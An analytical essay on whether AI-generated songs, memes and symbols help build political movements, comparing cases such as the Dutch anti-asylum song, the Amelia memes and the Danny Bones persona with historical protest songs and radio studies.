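Two of the symbols that spread most widely in 2025 needed no AI. One was the flag of the Straw Hat Pirates, a grinning skull in a straw hat, from the Japanese comic *One Piece*. The series has run since 1997, and its heroes fight a corrupt world government.

In the summer of 2025, the Indonesian president, Prabowo Subianto, called on people to fly the national flag before the country's 80th independence day. Some flew the pirate flag from *One Piece* instead (Mothership, *Youths in Indonesia, Nepal, & Philippines adopt 'One Piece' flag*, 2025). Disgruntled truck drivers were among the first to fly it, and it spread from their trucks to cars and houses, according to Fortune (2025). IBTimes UK's *One Piece Flag Protest Meaning* reports that students and artists also flew it at rallies against rising prices, unemployment and new rules on overloaded vehicles.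 Officials called the flag a provocation and began a crackdown, which made flying it a better sign of commitment.

Anime fans then spread the news abroad. An anime account on X was posting about the Indonesian flags by August 2, and when protesters in Nepal raised the same flag in September, Firstpost illustrated its report with a post by another *One Piece* fan. A photograph of the flag on the gates of a burning government building in Kathmandu went viral, and protesters also flew the flag in the Philippines, France, Madagascar and Peru. No central organization chose it for them, and their complaints differed from those in Nepal, where people were protesting against corruption, nepotism and censorship.

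The anime pirate flag worked because so many people already knew it. *From Indonesia to Nepal, anime pirate flag has become symbol* (The Star, 2025) reports that when the flag appeared in Jakarta, most Indonesian officials were baffled, while many young people understood it at once. A person who hung it on a truck could count on other fans to recognize it, and to know that he expected them to. That common knowledge had built up over the comic's 28 years. An image model could draw a better version of the skull in seconds, but no one would know what the new symbol stood for.

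Operation Raise the Colours relied on a much older flag and on more deliberate organizing. In the summer of 2025, a group called the Weoley Warriors began tying English and British flags to lampposts in the suburbs of Birmingham. It raised money from the public. People in other towns copied it through local Facebook groups, and some painted red crosses on roundabouts. At the same time, protests were spreading outside hotels that housed asylum seekers. The anti-extremism group Hope not Hate identified one of the campaign's founders as a longtime ally of the anti-Islam activist Tommy Robinson, and reported that the far-right party Britain First had donated flags.

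Here too the audience decided what the symbol meant. Some residents saw ordinary patriotism in the flags and others, sometimes on the same street, saw a warning to immigrants. It was also hard to judge how much support the flags represented. Each flag was evidence of commitment, as Otpor's fists were, but a few people with a van can cover a neighbourhood in an evening, and a resident who sees a hundred flags can't tell whether four neighbours put them up or a hundred. Organizers could exaggerate their numbers this way long before AI.

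Both campaigns support the sceptics' claim that grievances and networks come first, but they are weaker evidence that symbols add nothing. The pirate flag let truck drivers, students and artists show that they were on the same side, and it may have made the protests larger.

### Trial and error

Defenders of generated symbols can accept most of this and still have a good reply. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that more supply matters where there is unmet demand. A movement may have angry people and capable organizers but no song that anyone wants to sing. It used to have to wait for a songwriter, or for luck, but now it can generate and release hundreds of songs and keep the one that catches on. Spalexma did something like this, intentionally or not, when it released nearly 300 songs in about a year and had one enormous hit.

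Indonesia's protesters found their symbol in a comic, which suggests that people who want a symbol will usually find one. But we can't tell from successful movements how often others failed for lack of a good symbol, because those failures would probably have left little trace.

The sceptics' best answer is that every trial needs an audience. Generating 300 songs costs almost nothing, but somebody has to listen to them, and attention is scarce. Social media platforms can do some of the screening by showing each clip to a few hundred people. But they promote whatever people share, and people shared Spalexma's hit largely because they thought it was funny. A campaign that wants a song its supporters will sing seriously would do better to test songs on its own members. It needs members to do that, so the organization still has to come first, although AI could then save it a lot of time.

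A more modest claim is that generated songs could speed up a movement that already exists. This seems reasonable to me only for some movements, especially those without musicians or money, or whose members speak a language that few professional songwriters use. American conservatives had these resources, and a professional tribute to Kirk was on sale within two days.

### Evidence that would decide the question

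The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If membership and attendance start rising before a song or symbol appears, as they did after Kirk's death, it can't have caused the initial rise. If they rise only afterwards, it might have, though a common cause such as a scandal or a killing could explain both. Surveys of new members would help distinguish these explanations if they covered whom people knew in the movement before joining as well as what they had heard or seen.

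An experiment would be more convincing. A national campaign with branches in some towns but not others could randomly pick half the towns of each kind, promote a generated anthem there, and compare attendance at meetings across all the towns over the next six months. If a song can create a movement, attendance should rise even in towns with no branch, where someone would have to start one. If the trial-and-error argument is right, it should rise only in towns that already have a branch. A strict sceptic would expect little change anywhere. Play counts would be no substitute for attendance, since "We Are Charlie Kirk" would have scored highly on them.

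## The view that the main change is who makes political art

Other researchers are more interested in who makes generated anthems than in their effect on listeners, which counting attendance at meetings would measure. Someone who can't sing or draw can now make at home the kind of recording or film that a party used to commission from professionals. On this view, generative AI matters to politics mainly because supporters, hobbyists and people hoping to earn a little money now make the material themselves, mostly without hiding their methods.

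Researchers use the term "participatory propaganda" for material that supporters make, alter and spread, whether or not anyone directs them. Supporters did this with memes long before generative AI extended the practice to songs and films. If the view is right, a thousand songs about one cause may reflect real support, and the effort may not be wasted, because each sincere maker has spent an evening on the cause, more time than most listeners give it. But it is hard to tell whether makers are sincere when a video can also earn them money, as the fake R. Kelly song for Traoré did.

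### Interviews in India and Taiwan

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) is the best first-hand account of such makers. The researchers interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India that June, just after the national election. In Taiwan they spoke to people who work against online manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

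Fact-checkers and journalists in both places had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. They did see a great deal of other AI material, much of which flattered politicians or was obviously artificial. Daepp and colleagues therefore sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the creator hides the use of AI and whether the portrayal is flattering or hostile.

| | Open use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
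|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Soft fake, such as a candidate's cloned voice singing a song | Auth fake, which the candidate has authorized, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Hostile | Deep roast, such as a Bollywood scene of failure with opposition leaders' faces swapped in | Deepfake, such as a speech with a controversial statement added |

The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and found that they could do so without deceiving them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said he had deliberately made one image of a candidate cartoonish. He said people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real." Being open also kept creators out of trouble. After a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal, the founder of one AI startup began visibly watermarking his work. The owner of a popular Instagram page said his industry was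 small and nobody would hire him if he did something shady.

The sceptics Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that AI falsehoods had little effect because people already had all the falsehoods they wanted. Daepp and colleagues instead think Indian creators held back from making deepfakes because they feared prosecution and a ruined reputation. Limited demand would restrict open propaganda as much as deceptive propaganda, but those fears hardly deter people from making a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Daepp and colleagues therefore predict that open and flattering material will multiply. The cases from 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction, though they are only the ones that became famous.

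The law and the fear of bad publicity also restrain only people with a reputation to protect. One influencer said that when paid posters were pushing a hashtag, ChatGPT could write more varied captions than a hired writer, which made observers less likely to notice the campaign. This technique, known as AIPasta, depends on hiding the coordination. The Indian trade in political content therefore included both openly published cartoons and covert campaigns.

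The creators were describing their own motives to outsiders, and few people in that position would admit that they had set out to deceive voters. Daepp and colleagues did not interview creators in Taiwan. They also did not interview audiences in either place, so Shrivastav's remark about what viewers care about is a professional's opinion rather than a measurement.

Their four categories also cover only portrayals of politicians. Many of the best-known generated songs portray no politician and are hostile to a group, usually migrants. A politician can sue for defamation, but a group as large as "asylum seekers" generally can't, so the legal fears that made Indian creators careful would restrain the maker of an anti-migrant song much less.

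### The Dutch song against asylum centres

One such maker calls himself JW "Broken Veteran". He says he comes from Rotterdam, fought in Afghanistan and has post-traumatic stress disorder. He had made almost 200 songs with AI since April 2025. The early ones were about war and mental health, but by June he was attacking pro-Palestinian protesters, pronouns and asylum seekers. "I can't sing, but I can write poems," he said, and he saw no reason not to use AI tools since they were available.

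On October 9, 2025 he released "Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC", a title that means "We say no, no, no to an asylum seekers' centre". The lyrics describe a country going under because of newcomers, where anyone who objects gets called a racist. A second version, in the fast Dutch dance style known as hardcore, became more popular. It entered the national singles chart at number 28 on November 1 and peaked at number 5. By November 7 people in the Netherlands were streaming it more than 200,000 times a day on Spotify, where only a Taylor Swift song ranked higher.

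The song had earned its maker over €3,300 by November 3. That is good money for one song by a hobbyist, but it averages about €17 for each song he had made. Pulse Z reports that several of his other tracks also entered the Dutch Spotify charts, although the hit may have helped the others chart.

The grievance predated the song, as the sceptics would expect. People had recently demonstrated against asylum centres in several places, and a commentator in the newspaper de Volkskrant called the song a worrying signal because of those demonstrations. But no party or campaign is known to have commissioned it. One man appears to have made it at home, which would have been very unlikely for a top-five single before generative AI.

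People asked Spotify to remove the song under its rules against inciting hatred or violence. Spotify refused, saying the song did not break them. A Dutch lawyer, Emile van Reydt, thought the song stayed just within the law because its lyrics were vague and did not attack a specifically defined group. The OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands* (2025), an entry in that intergovernmental body's database of AI incidents, however, classes the song as an incident in which harm has already happened, because the song spread exclusionary content. The database labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

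Opponents of the song decided to beat it on the chart. According to *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat*, in the university newspaper Ad Valvas, the idea came from Olivia Jaeggi, a student at the University of Amsterdam. She drafted a message asking people to stream another song until it reached number one, but she didn't want the campaign to benefit Taylor Swift. Isa Boere, a student at another Amsterdam university who also reports for Ad Valvas, saw the message in her theatre group's chat. She proposed "Vrijheid, gelijkheid, zusterschap" ("Freedom, equality, sisterhood") by Sophie Straat, a human singer from Amsterdam. The feminist group Dolle Mina passed the message on, and other accounts credit that group with starting the campaign. Straat's song reached number one on November 9, or on November 11 according to Ad Valvas.

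Critics called this market manipulation, and they were partly right, because the chart now mostly measured how well Straat's supporters had organized rather than how many people liked either song. Some people left the song playing on mute for hours, until they learned that muted streams did not count. But the participants were real and had openly asked each other to take part, so this wasn't astroturfing.

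On November 11 the anti-asylum song disappeared from streaming services after more than 1.5 million streams. Its maker said he had not taken it down and suspected a hacker. Spotify said the song's distributor, DistroKid, had withdrawn it. The maker had already announced that he would stop making protest music because of threats, and had released a last song, "My Final Chord", on November 4. He had needed nobody's help to record a hit, but he still depended on a company to distribute it, and he had no band, label or organization to support him when he was threatened.

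The Dutch Council for Refugees answered with its own AI song, "Ja, ja, ja, zo is Nederland" ("Yes, yes, yes, that's how the Netherlands is"), a carnival tune praising what different cultures bring to the country. Ad Valvas reports that applications to volunteer for the council rose after the news coverage of the anti-asylum song, though it gives no figures. Boere, who had never been involved in activism before, joined Dolle Mina. She and Jaeggi thought their campaign had worked because people could take part so easily and could do so anonymously.

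The clearest signs of mobilization are among the song's opponents. These signs are modest, and it is impossible to say whether the volunteers were responding to the hostile song, the campaign against it or the publicity around both. The opponents did keep going for a while, though. According to *Sophie Straat*, the festival Into the Great Wide Open's page about the singer, Dolle Mina later helped her song reach 713th place in the Top 2000, an annual radio countdown chosen by listeners.

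### Anti-migrant songs in France, Germany and Ireland

One forerunner of the Dutch song was "Je partira pas" (ungrammatical French for "I won't leave"), a generated song that spread across TikTok, YouTube and other platforms during the 2024 French elections. Its message to migrants was that they would have to go home once Jordan Bardella, the leader of the far-right National Rally, took power. ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* found that people danced to it, set footage of far-right rallies to it and translated it into other languages. But they took it up during a campaign that already had a party, a candidate and a large following.

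In Germany, amateurs and a party were making anti-migrant songs at the same time, and their work can look and sound much the same. The OECD's *AI-Generated Song with Racist Lyrics Sparks Controversy in Germany* (2024) records more than 4.1 million streams, and a place in Spotify's German top 50, for a song by Butterbro, who used AI for the music and vocals. The song's title contains "Talahon", a derogatory word for young men from migrant families. The youth wing of the far-right party Alternative for Germany made a dance track about deportation, with an AI video of blond people celebrating as migrants are sent away.

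In the most recent case, from Ireland, the AI artist Giddymethat had 35,400 monthly listeners on Spotify and over 100,000 views on YouTube after one month of activity, according to *How AI Music is Advancing Far Right Narratives in Ireland* (Newell, 2026). The songs attack the European Union, climate policy and immigration. They follow the news closely, taking up the fuel protests of April 2026, the confidence vote that followed and the €336,000 the state had spent on a bicycle shelter at parliament. Newell argues that this speed lets a maker test one message after another before anyone can respond.

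Newell also noticed that many of the YouTube comments came from outside Ireland, particularly from German-speaking regions. Someone in Austria may sincerely like a song about Irish sovereignty, but can't vote in Ireland and is unlikely to march there. The listeners may well share an identity, perhaps as Europeans who oppose immigration, but not the Irish one the songs describe.

Researchers who study far-right music find much of this familiar. Helen Young told ArtsHub that the far right had been using music for 40 to 50 years to recruit people and hold members together. Liam Gillespie, a criminologist, described going to concerts as a ritual that strengthens the bond between members. Generated singers can't easily provide that ritual, though a group can play generated tracks at parties or rallies it organizes itself.

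### Amelia

Amelia, the most successful generated symbol of 2026, began as a character in *Pathways*, an online game meant to warn teenagers in the north-east of England about radicalization. Shout Out UK, a British non-profit, launched the game in 2023 with Home Office funding through Prevent, the government's programme against radicalization. Players guide a teenager called Charlie, whose friend Amelia, a goth girl with purple hair, urges him to join anti-immigration protests. If players keep taking her advice, Charlie may be referred to Prevent. In January 2026 critics on social media rediscovered the game and complained that it treated mainstream opinions as extremism, according to Ynetnews' *UK government's 'own goal'*.

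People then began to generate pictures and videos with Amelia as the heroine. She led medieval knights into battle, stood in for the Lady of the Lake and warned Paddington Bear about radical Islam. Kovaliuk (2026), in *Inter- and crossmodal resemiotization in AI-generated political memes*, analysed 100 of these memes to see how each element's meaning had changed. In the game, Amelia holds a Union Jack and a "no entry" sign in front of an angry crowd, so the flag looks like a threat and her hair like a mark of radicalism. In one meme, the flag is painted on a brick wall behind her in warm lamplight. In another, she smiles in front of Parliament, above a caption that thanks the government for creating her and adds "she's ours now". Kovaliuk concludes that the memes present Britain as a cosy home that its people have lost and must win back.

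But Kovaliuk chose memes about nostalgia and left out the overtly racist and sexualized ones, so the sample is milder than what a visitor to X would have seen. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* describes videos in which Amelia hits the prime minister and hurls racist and homophobic insults. In *Amelia, the AI-generated character co-opted and monetised online* (2026), published by the extremism research group ISD, an ISD analyst remarked that many versions sexualized her while similar accounts accused migrants of being sexual predators.

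Many people clearly took part in spreading Amelia as a symbol of English resistance, but it is unclear how British the enthusiasm was. Matteo Bergamini, the founder of Shout Out UK, says that most of the far-right networks spreading the images were based abroad. Elon Musk, who owns X and had 233 million followers there, helped publicize the symbol by reposting a message from an account in Amelia's name. German users invented a counterpart called Maria, who wears a dirndl, and Dutch users invented one called Emma.

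Some of them were after money. The Star reports that the account in Amelia's name, apparently based in Britain, was selling a cryptocurrency named after her. In *The Monetisation of Outrage*, Bergamini calls the coin a "pump and dump" scheme, in which promoters talk up a price and then sell to latecomers. He also says that AI chatbots, including X's Grok, were producing memes at scale to keep the outrage profitable. Bergamini is not neutral, since he was campaigning for rules to stop such earnings and his staff had received threats, which the police were investigating. But the coin existed, and its sellers profited from attention whether or not they cared about immigration.

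Amelia may also have drawn people to a street protest, and at least gave them a costume. Members of a group called the Women's Safety Initiative gathered in London's Parliament Square in purple wigs and chanted "We are all Amelia." They said they were protesting against sexual crimes by illegal migrants, and accused the government of sacrificing women's safety. The wigs worked much as the suffragettes' ribbons had, at least for people who had seen the memes.

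Amelia's rapid rise is difficult for the sceptics to explain. The anime pirate flag drew on common knowledge that had built up over 28 years. Amelia was probably almost unknown outside one corner of England before January, yet within weeks she was recognizable enough for people to dress up as her. Generated images can evidently produce common knowledge much faster than a comic book can. It helped that the story of a government inventing its own critics' mascot was funny and that newspapers repeated it. Without that story, a newly invented girl with purple hair might not have caught on.

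The sceptics' account otherwise holds up. The women already belonged to a group, and their complaint was older than the meme. Ynetnews says the demonstration would have been unremarkable without the costumes. Amelia drew attention to it and perhaps made it more fun to attend, but nothing indicates that she brought in women who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### Professionals who look like amateurs

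The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) revealed that Danny Bones, a rapper with a working-class persona, was an AI creation. In the video for his nationalist track "This Is England", he leads a crowd of men carrying English flags. An anonymous "collective" called the Node Project had made him. The far-right party Advance UK had paid the Node Project to produce the main video for the party's campaign in the Gorton and Denton by-election, and that video reused some of the Danny Bones material. The Bureau later identified the people behind the character as a music producer and a 3D artist, who called him "an art project".

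The Danny Bones case counts against the idea that most makers are now ordinary supporters who work in the open. The two people behind him already had professional skills. AI mainly gave them an invented frontman, an angry young man from the class they wanted to speak for, who would never contradict them. Listeners who took him for a real rapper were wrong about who was talking to them, and voters who saw the party's video could not tell that the party had bought the work.

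Exposure did not ruin the project either. Bergamini reports that the Node Project presented itself as the victim of a media smear and urged supporters to buy memberships at £20 to £100. Four Danny Bones cryptocurrencies also appeared. Creators in India, by contrast, had feared losing work if they were caught deceiving people. An audience that already distrusts journalists may treat exposure as a recommendation. Concern for reputation would then deter deception much less than Daepp and colleagues found.

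The case also makes the rest of the evidence harder to interpret. A lonely hobbyist, a contractor and someone seeking advertising money can all release songs through the same distributor under invented names. Most of what the public knows about the Dutch maker's life comes from him. Nobody has traced who made a random sample of political songs, so the claim that supporters now make most of this material rests on a few creators who gave interviews or whom reporters found.

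### Hatred and self-expression

People who accept that the makers of political art have changed still disagree about whether to welcome the change, and most of those who study extremism do not. In *Melodies of Malice*, Lopes (2024) examined a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users had devoted thousands of posts to making propaganda songs with AI. Beginners posted their attempts, more experienced users told them how to improve the rhyme or style, and the beginners returned with better versions. Users produced racist and antisemitic songs in several languages, and often set the same lyrics to rock, country and classical music to reach different listeners. At least one song encouraged terrorist attacks.

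Lopes worries about radicalized listeners, but the threads may be stronger evidence of group formation. The users had a shared project, taught each other and celebrated when their work appeared on larger platforms. This seems much like the companionship that recruits to a movement usually need, even if the members were anonymous and already shared the ideology. The activity can also become solitary, as some users reported listening only to songs they had generated themselves.

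The case for welcoming the change starts with people who have something to say but can't put it to music. The Dutch maker fits this description as well as the other one. He began with songs about war and his mental health, wrote words he evidently meant, and told an interviewer that he had nothing against foreigners in general, only people who disrupt the country. Singers have long been free to offend, and a rule that only trained musicians may do so would be hard to defend. But knowing that the author couldn't sing doesn't help an asylum seeker who hears a whole club sing the chorus. Both descriptions of the song are accurate, and they differ mainly in whether they focus on the maker or on the people he was singing about.

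Most of the famous European cases are hostile to migrants, whereas one might expect them to come from all sides of politics if AI simply gave a voice to people without musical skill. This may be partly because researchers of extremism look for such songs. It may also be that few professional musicians want to write them, so people with these opinions had a shortage of songs and gained the most from tools that would generate songs with almost any lyrics. The Dutch chart battle fits this explanation, because the song's maker had to generate his own track, while its opponents could pick a suitable one from a popular singer's existing catalogue. The explanation works less well for the United States, where professionals such as Tom MacDonald serve the conservative market.

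Coulibaly, Ly and colleagues used the same tools for the opposite purpose in Mali, a country with serious tensions between communities. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* (2026) describes their three-day workshop, where 30 people made songs about reconciliation. Ten participants came from government ministries, nine from the National Youth Council and six from women's organizations, and five were students of traditional music. They used chatbots to write and translate lyrics and Suno to produce the recordings. They finished twelve songs, some of which switch between Bambara, Fulfulde, Songhay, Tamasheq and French within a few lines.

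The work was slow by the standards of the technology, with each song taking 8 to 12 attempts. Participants rejected versions most often because the instruments were wrong. Vague prompts produced stereotypes of African music. Suno mispronounced the national languages unless users spelled words out phonetically, and it tended to replace the imzad, a one-stringed Tuareg instrument, with an ordinary violin. Automatic moderation flagged harmless words, including "Niger", the name of a neighbouring country and of the river that runs through Mali. Song generators therefore still work much better in Dutch than in Tamasheq.

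Thirteen of the participants answered a survey afterwards. About 85% of them thought the songs reflected Malian musical heritage authentically, and participants also reported a stronger sense of cultural belonging and more confidence in dialogue. Coulibaly and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence. The most enthusiastic participants were probably the most likely to answer, the workshop was still fresh in their minds, and some may have felt obliged to be positive. There was also no comparison group, and three days of making music with people from other communities might have had the same effect with ordinary instruments.

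The songs were not politically neutral either. One praises the Alliance of Sahel States, which the military governments of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso founded in 2023, and the authorities promoted the workshop's output during a national week of reconciliation. The participants made the songs themselves and seem to have enjoyed it, but a third of them worked for the state. To find out whether the songs reconciled anyone outside the workshop, researchers would have to study listeners, preferably in communities that had sent nobody to it.

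## Whether songs moved people to act in the past

Old songs are easier to study than new ones in that we know what the people who sang them did afterward, but it is harder to tell whether the songs influenced what they did. A crowd that has already decided to march will usually sing on the way, and marchers remember the singing, so a song can become famous for a protest that would have happened without it.

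Historians can often establish who organized the singing and whether the action came first, but seldom what would have happened without the singing. Economists and sociologists have approached that question by comparing places that could receive a radio station with places that could not. Their evidence about cause is stronger but much less specific about songs.

### "We Shall Overcome"

In October 1945 a thousand members of a tobacco workers' union went on strike for higher pay at a cigar factory in Charleston, South Carolina. The strike failed the following April. Lucille Simmons, a striker who sang in a church choir, turned the hymn "I'll Be All Right" into "We Will Overcome". According to the Library of Congress (2014), the words also draw partly on "I'll Overcome Some Day", which the Reverend Charles Tindley wrote in 1903. *We Shall Overcome and the Southern Black Freedom Struggle* (Garrow,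 2018) follows the song from the strikers' picket line to the civil rights movement.

A month later two of the strikers attended a workshop at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained union organizers. Zilphia Horton, who led the singing there, learned the song from them and taught it to union groups for years. She also passed it to the folk singer Pete Seeger, who changed "will" to "shall" because it "opens the mouth wider". For more than a decade the song had a small following among trade unionists and folk musicians. A New York choir's recording of it sold 500 copies in 1952.

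The song then spread across the South in about a month. Black students had begun a wave of sit-ins at segregated lunch counters on February 1, 1960. On April 2, Guy Carawan, Horton's successor, taught the song to 83 students from twenty colleges at a Highlander workshop. Two weeks later he led it at the meeting that founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), where, according to the Highlander Center, people stood and joined hands. Three days after that, he led it outside City Hall in Nashville.

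The sit-ins were therefore two months old when Carawan taught the students their anthem, so the song can't have started them. It seems to have done more to give people courage. One night in July 1959, twenty armed officers raided Highlander, supposedly looking for illegal liquor, and the guests sat in the dark. They sang for a couple of hours and added a verse, "We are not afraid". Jamila Jones, who was about fourteen, recalled that an officer, shaking, asked whether she had to sing so loud. She told this story 52 years later, but Carawan had described the singing in a letter within three days of the raid.

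Organizers also taught people how to sing it. When SNCC sent two young field workers to Albany, Georgia, in 1961, a student named Bernice Johnson already knew "I'll Overcome" from church. One of the field workers, Cordell Reagon, stopped her mid-song and taught her the movement's version, which used "we" instead of "I" and was sung with joined hands. That December Martin Luther King Jr. came to Albany, intending to stay one day. The congregation broke into the song as he stopped speaking, and Pat Watters, a reporter who was in the church, thought their fervour made it impossible for King to leave. By the following evening King was in jail, and the campaign went on for months. If Watters was right, the singing changed an important decision, though a local leader had also called a march for the next day.

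People could sing a movement's songs without supporting its cause. In August 1962, police in Albany arrested thirteen Black protesters outside City Hall, and some of the officers watching quietly sang along to "We Shall Overcome". The police chief told journalists that his men had done so before.

### Estonia's song festivals

Estonians had been organizing mass singing for over a century before it helped bring down a government. Choral societies were important to social life in nineteenth-century Europe. *In Tune*, a chapter on music and nation-building, describes how the Baltic peoples adopted the German song festival for their own national purposes. Estonia held its first in 1869. The festivals continued under Soviet rule, though the authorities controlled the programme.

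Estonia's political movement began in 1987 with opposition to a Soviet plan to mine phosphorite in the north of the country, according to Eesti.ca's *30 years since the most important Singing Revolution concert*. In May 1988 the singer Ivo Linna performed five new patriotic songs by the composer Alo Mattiisen at a pop festival in Tartu. In June crowds gathered spontaneously at the Song Festival Grounds in Tallinn, the capital, and sang into the night. A week later the activist Heinz Valk named the movement the Singing Revolution.

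On September 11 an estimated 300,000 people, about a fifth of the population, came to the same grounds, though Estonian World notes that the number is still disputed. This time the Popular Front, a new mass movement that wanted self-government, organized the event. Choirs and rock bands played between the political speeches, and people at that summer's festivals flew the blue, black and white flag that the Soviet Union had banned, as New East Archive describes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that many people best remembered an unofficial anthem, "My Fatherland Is My Love", which the authorities had also once banned.

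The festivals had given Estonians choirs that rehearsed regularly, a place to assemble and many songs that nearly everyone knew. ENRS's *Revolution by Song* relates this to social capital, the ties and trust that people build by doing things together. Singing also made a political gathering look like a concert, which was presumably harder for officials to break up. When a few hundred thousand people knew the words of a forbidden song, each of them learned how many others had remembered it in private.

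Mattiisen's songs were only weeks old when the night singing began, so a movement can take up new music very quickly. A well-known singer and a busy festival season helped the songs spread, and Mattiisen had borrowed from songs of the nineteenth-century national awakening. It is impossible to say whether Estonia would have become independent in 1991 without them. Latvia and Lithuania, which became independent at the same time, are no use as a comparison because they had song festivals too. Several Soviet republics with no such tradition also became independent that year, when the central government collapsed.

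### The Horst-Wessel-Lied

At first, people sang the Nazi anthem by choice. Horst Wessel, a young leader of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, wrote its words in Berlin in 1929 and set them to an existing tune. SA men sang it on marches through districts where the Communists were strong. A Communist shot Wessel in January 1930, and he died the next month. Joseph Goebbels, who ran the party in Berlin, made him a martyr and his song the party's anthem.

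An SA man who sang the Horst Wessel Song in a hostile street risked a beating, and his comrades could see him take that risk. The song probably helped hold such men together, but there is little reason to think it recruited voters. The Nazi Party's share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930, during an economic collapse. Its support had already begun to climb in state elections in 1929, before most Germans could have heard of Wessel.

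After Hitler took power in 1933, the state made the Horst Wessel Song a second national anthem. Germans had to sing it on public occasions with their right arms raised, so singing it was now little evidence of belief, since frightened people sang it along with convinced Nazis. Compulsory singing made anyone who kept silent conspicuous, and a private opponent in a full square could see only people who appeared to agree with the government. This helped the regime control people, but it depended on police, and the song alone could not have had the same effect.

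### The search for an American war song

During the Second World War, the United States government tried to get a great war song written and never got one, as Kathleen Smith recounts in *God Bless America* (2003). The Office of War Information, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1942 to run wartime information and propaganda, wanted a successor to "Over There", George M. Cohan's 1917 hit. Officials urged New York's commercial songwriters to produce rousing songs about what the country was fighting for, and complained about the sentimental ones they wrote instead. The lyricist Oscar Hammerstein II chaired a committee that promoted suitable songs.

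Songwriters wrote many war songs, but the public mostly preferred love songs and "White Christmas", which doesn't mention the war. Frank Loesser's "Praise the Lord and Pass the Ammunition" was a hit in 1942, but it did not become the song of the war, as "Over There" had in the First World War. Habits had also changed since 1917, when many families bought sheet music and sang it round a piano. By 1942 they mostly listened to records and the radio, or danced.

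This episode is a strong test of whether the supply of songs was the problem. The government had some of the best songwriters in the world, national radio networks willing to help, and a public that overwhelmingly supported the cause, yet it could not get people to adopt the kind of song it wanted. A music generator could have produced a hundred thousand songs where New York's songwriters produced a few thousand, and perhaps one would have caught on. But they would all have competed for the same listeners, who had shown fairly clearly that they wanted something else.

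The lack of an anthem did no visible harm either. About 16 million Americans served in the armed forces, most of them as conscripts, and millions more bought war bonds. A state that can draft and pay people needs a song less than a movement that relies on volunteers does, so the failure is better evidence of how songs catch on than of whether movements need them.

### Radio and the textile strikes

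Cotton mill workers in the American South struck repeatedly between 1929 and 1934, and some 400,000 of them walked out in 1934. Roscigno and Danaher (2004) argue in *The Voice of Southern Labor* that music and radio helped cause these strikes. In their account of the 1929 strike at the Loray Mill in Gastonia, North Carolina, managers fired several workers for attending a meeting, and others crowded into the small union hall and sang hymns. Fred Beal, a Communist organizer, noticed that they knew no strike songs and typed out copies of "Solidarity" for them. The workers voted unanimously to strike, and about 1,800 of the mill's 2,200 workers took part on the first day.

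In another passage Beal, an organizer who believed in songs, describes bystanders edging towards a line of singing marchers, moving their lips and then falling in behind. He was writing about his own success, but the scene is plausible, and it is one of the few eyewitness descriptions of a song apparently drawing in people who had been holding back.

The order of events at Gastonia makes it harder to argue that songs caused the strike. Fifty workers had already staged an unofficial strike in 1928, and in both Gastonia and Marion, another mill town, workers began organizing before any union arrived. "Cotton Mill Colic", the best-known complaint about mill life to come out of Gastonia, dates from 1930, after the strike. Southern Cultures describes the strike as one of the first in the region to inspire a large body of songs written for it. The evidence that the strike led to songs is therefore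 at least as strong as the evidence that songs led to the strike, although the later songs could have helped in 1934.

Radio could have carried songs from one town to the next. Mill hands who had become musicians sang about low pay and long hours on the new southern stations, which also carried Roosevelt's talks from 1933. Workers listening in one town learned that people in other mills had the same complaints and that the president seemed to be on their side. Roscigno and Danaher compared where stations opened with where workers struck, and concluded that nearby stations made walkouts more likely and helped them spread between towns. Roscigno, Danaher and Summers-Effler (2002) also analysed the words of the strike songs in *Music, culture and social movements*, and argue that music can be fundamental to a movement's culture. Lyrics are good evidence of the singers' grievances, but not of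 how listeners acted.

Radio stations tended to open in larger and better-connected places, where workers could also travel more easily, read newspapers and hear from organizers. Mill workers near a station might therefore have struck more often even if it had played no songs, which weakens the comparison.

### Using hills to estimate the effect of a broadcast

Economists have found a partial way round this by using hills. A radio signal weakens with distance, and high ground blocks it. Given a transmitter's location, power and frequency, and a map of the terrain, a computer model can predict how strong the signal was in every village or county. The researcher then runs the model again as if the land were flat, and estimates an equation of roughly this form:

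outcome = *a* + *b* × (actual signal) + *c* × (signal if the land were flat) + other local characteristics + error

The term with *c* accounts for whatever goes with being close to a transmitter, such as being close to a city. The term with *b* then captures the difference between places that would receive the station equally well if a ridge didn't block the signal to one of them. People rarely choose where to live based on radio reception, so this difference in reception is close to accidental. If the places that could hear the station behaved differently, the station is the likely reason. Benjamin Olken introduced the approach in a 2009 study of Indonesian villages.

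Wang (2022), in *Waves of Empowerment*, studied radio stations for Black listeners in the American South. A rise of one standard deviation in signal strength, a typical difference between counties, increased the share of Black residents registered to vote in 1960 by about 4 percentage points, or 14% of the average. It also raised the chance that a county had a branch of the NAACP, the main civil rights organization, in 1964 by 13 percentage points, from an average of 32.5%. Two checks make this fairly convincing. The signals of the general national networks had no such effect, and counties that would later receive Black radio were no more likely to have an NAACP branch in 1942, before the stations existed. Black southerners could lose their jobs or suffer worse for registering to vote, so this is evidence of mobilization and not merely of changed opinions.

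### Nazi radio before and after 1933

The German case is especially useful because control of the radio transmitters changed while they stayed in the same places. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, compares Nazi support in places with stronger and weaker signals. The democratic government kept the Nazis off the air and, around the end of the 1920s, introduced political news that favoured it. The Nazi vote then grew more slowly in places with access to radio.

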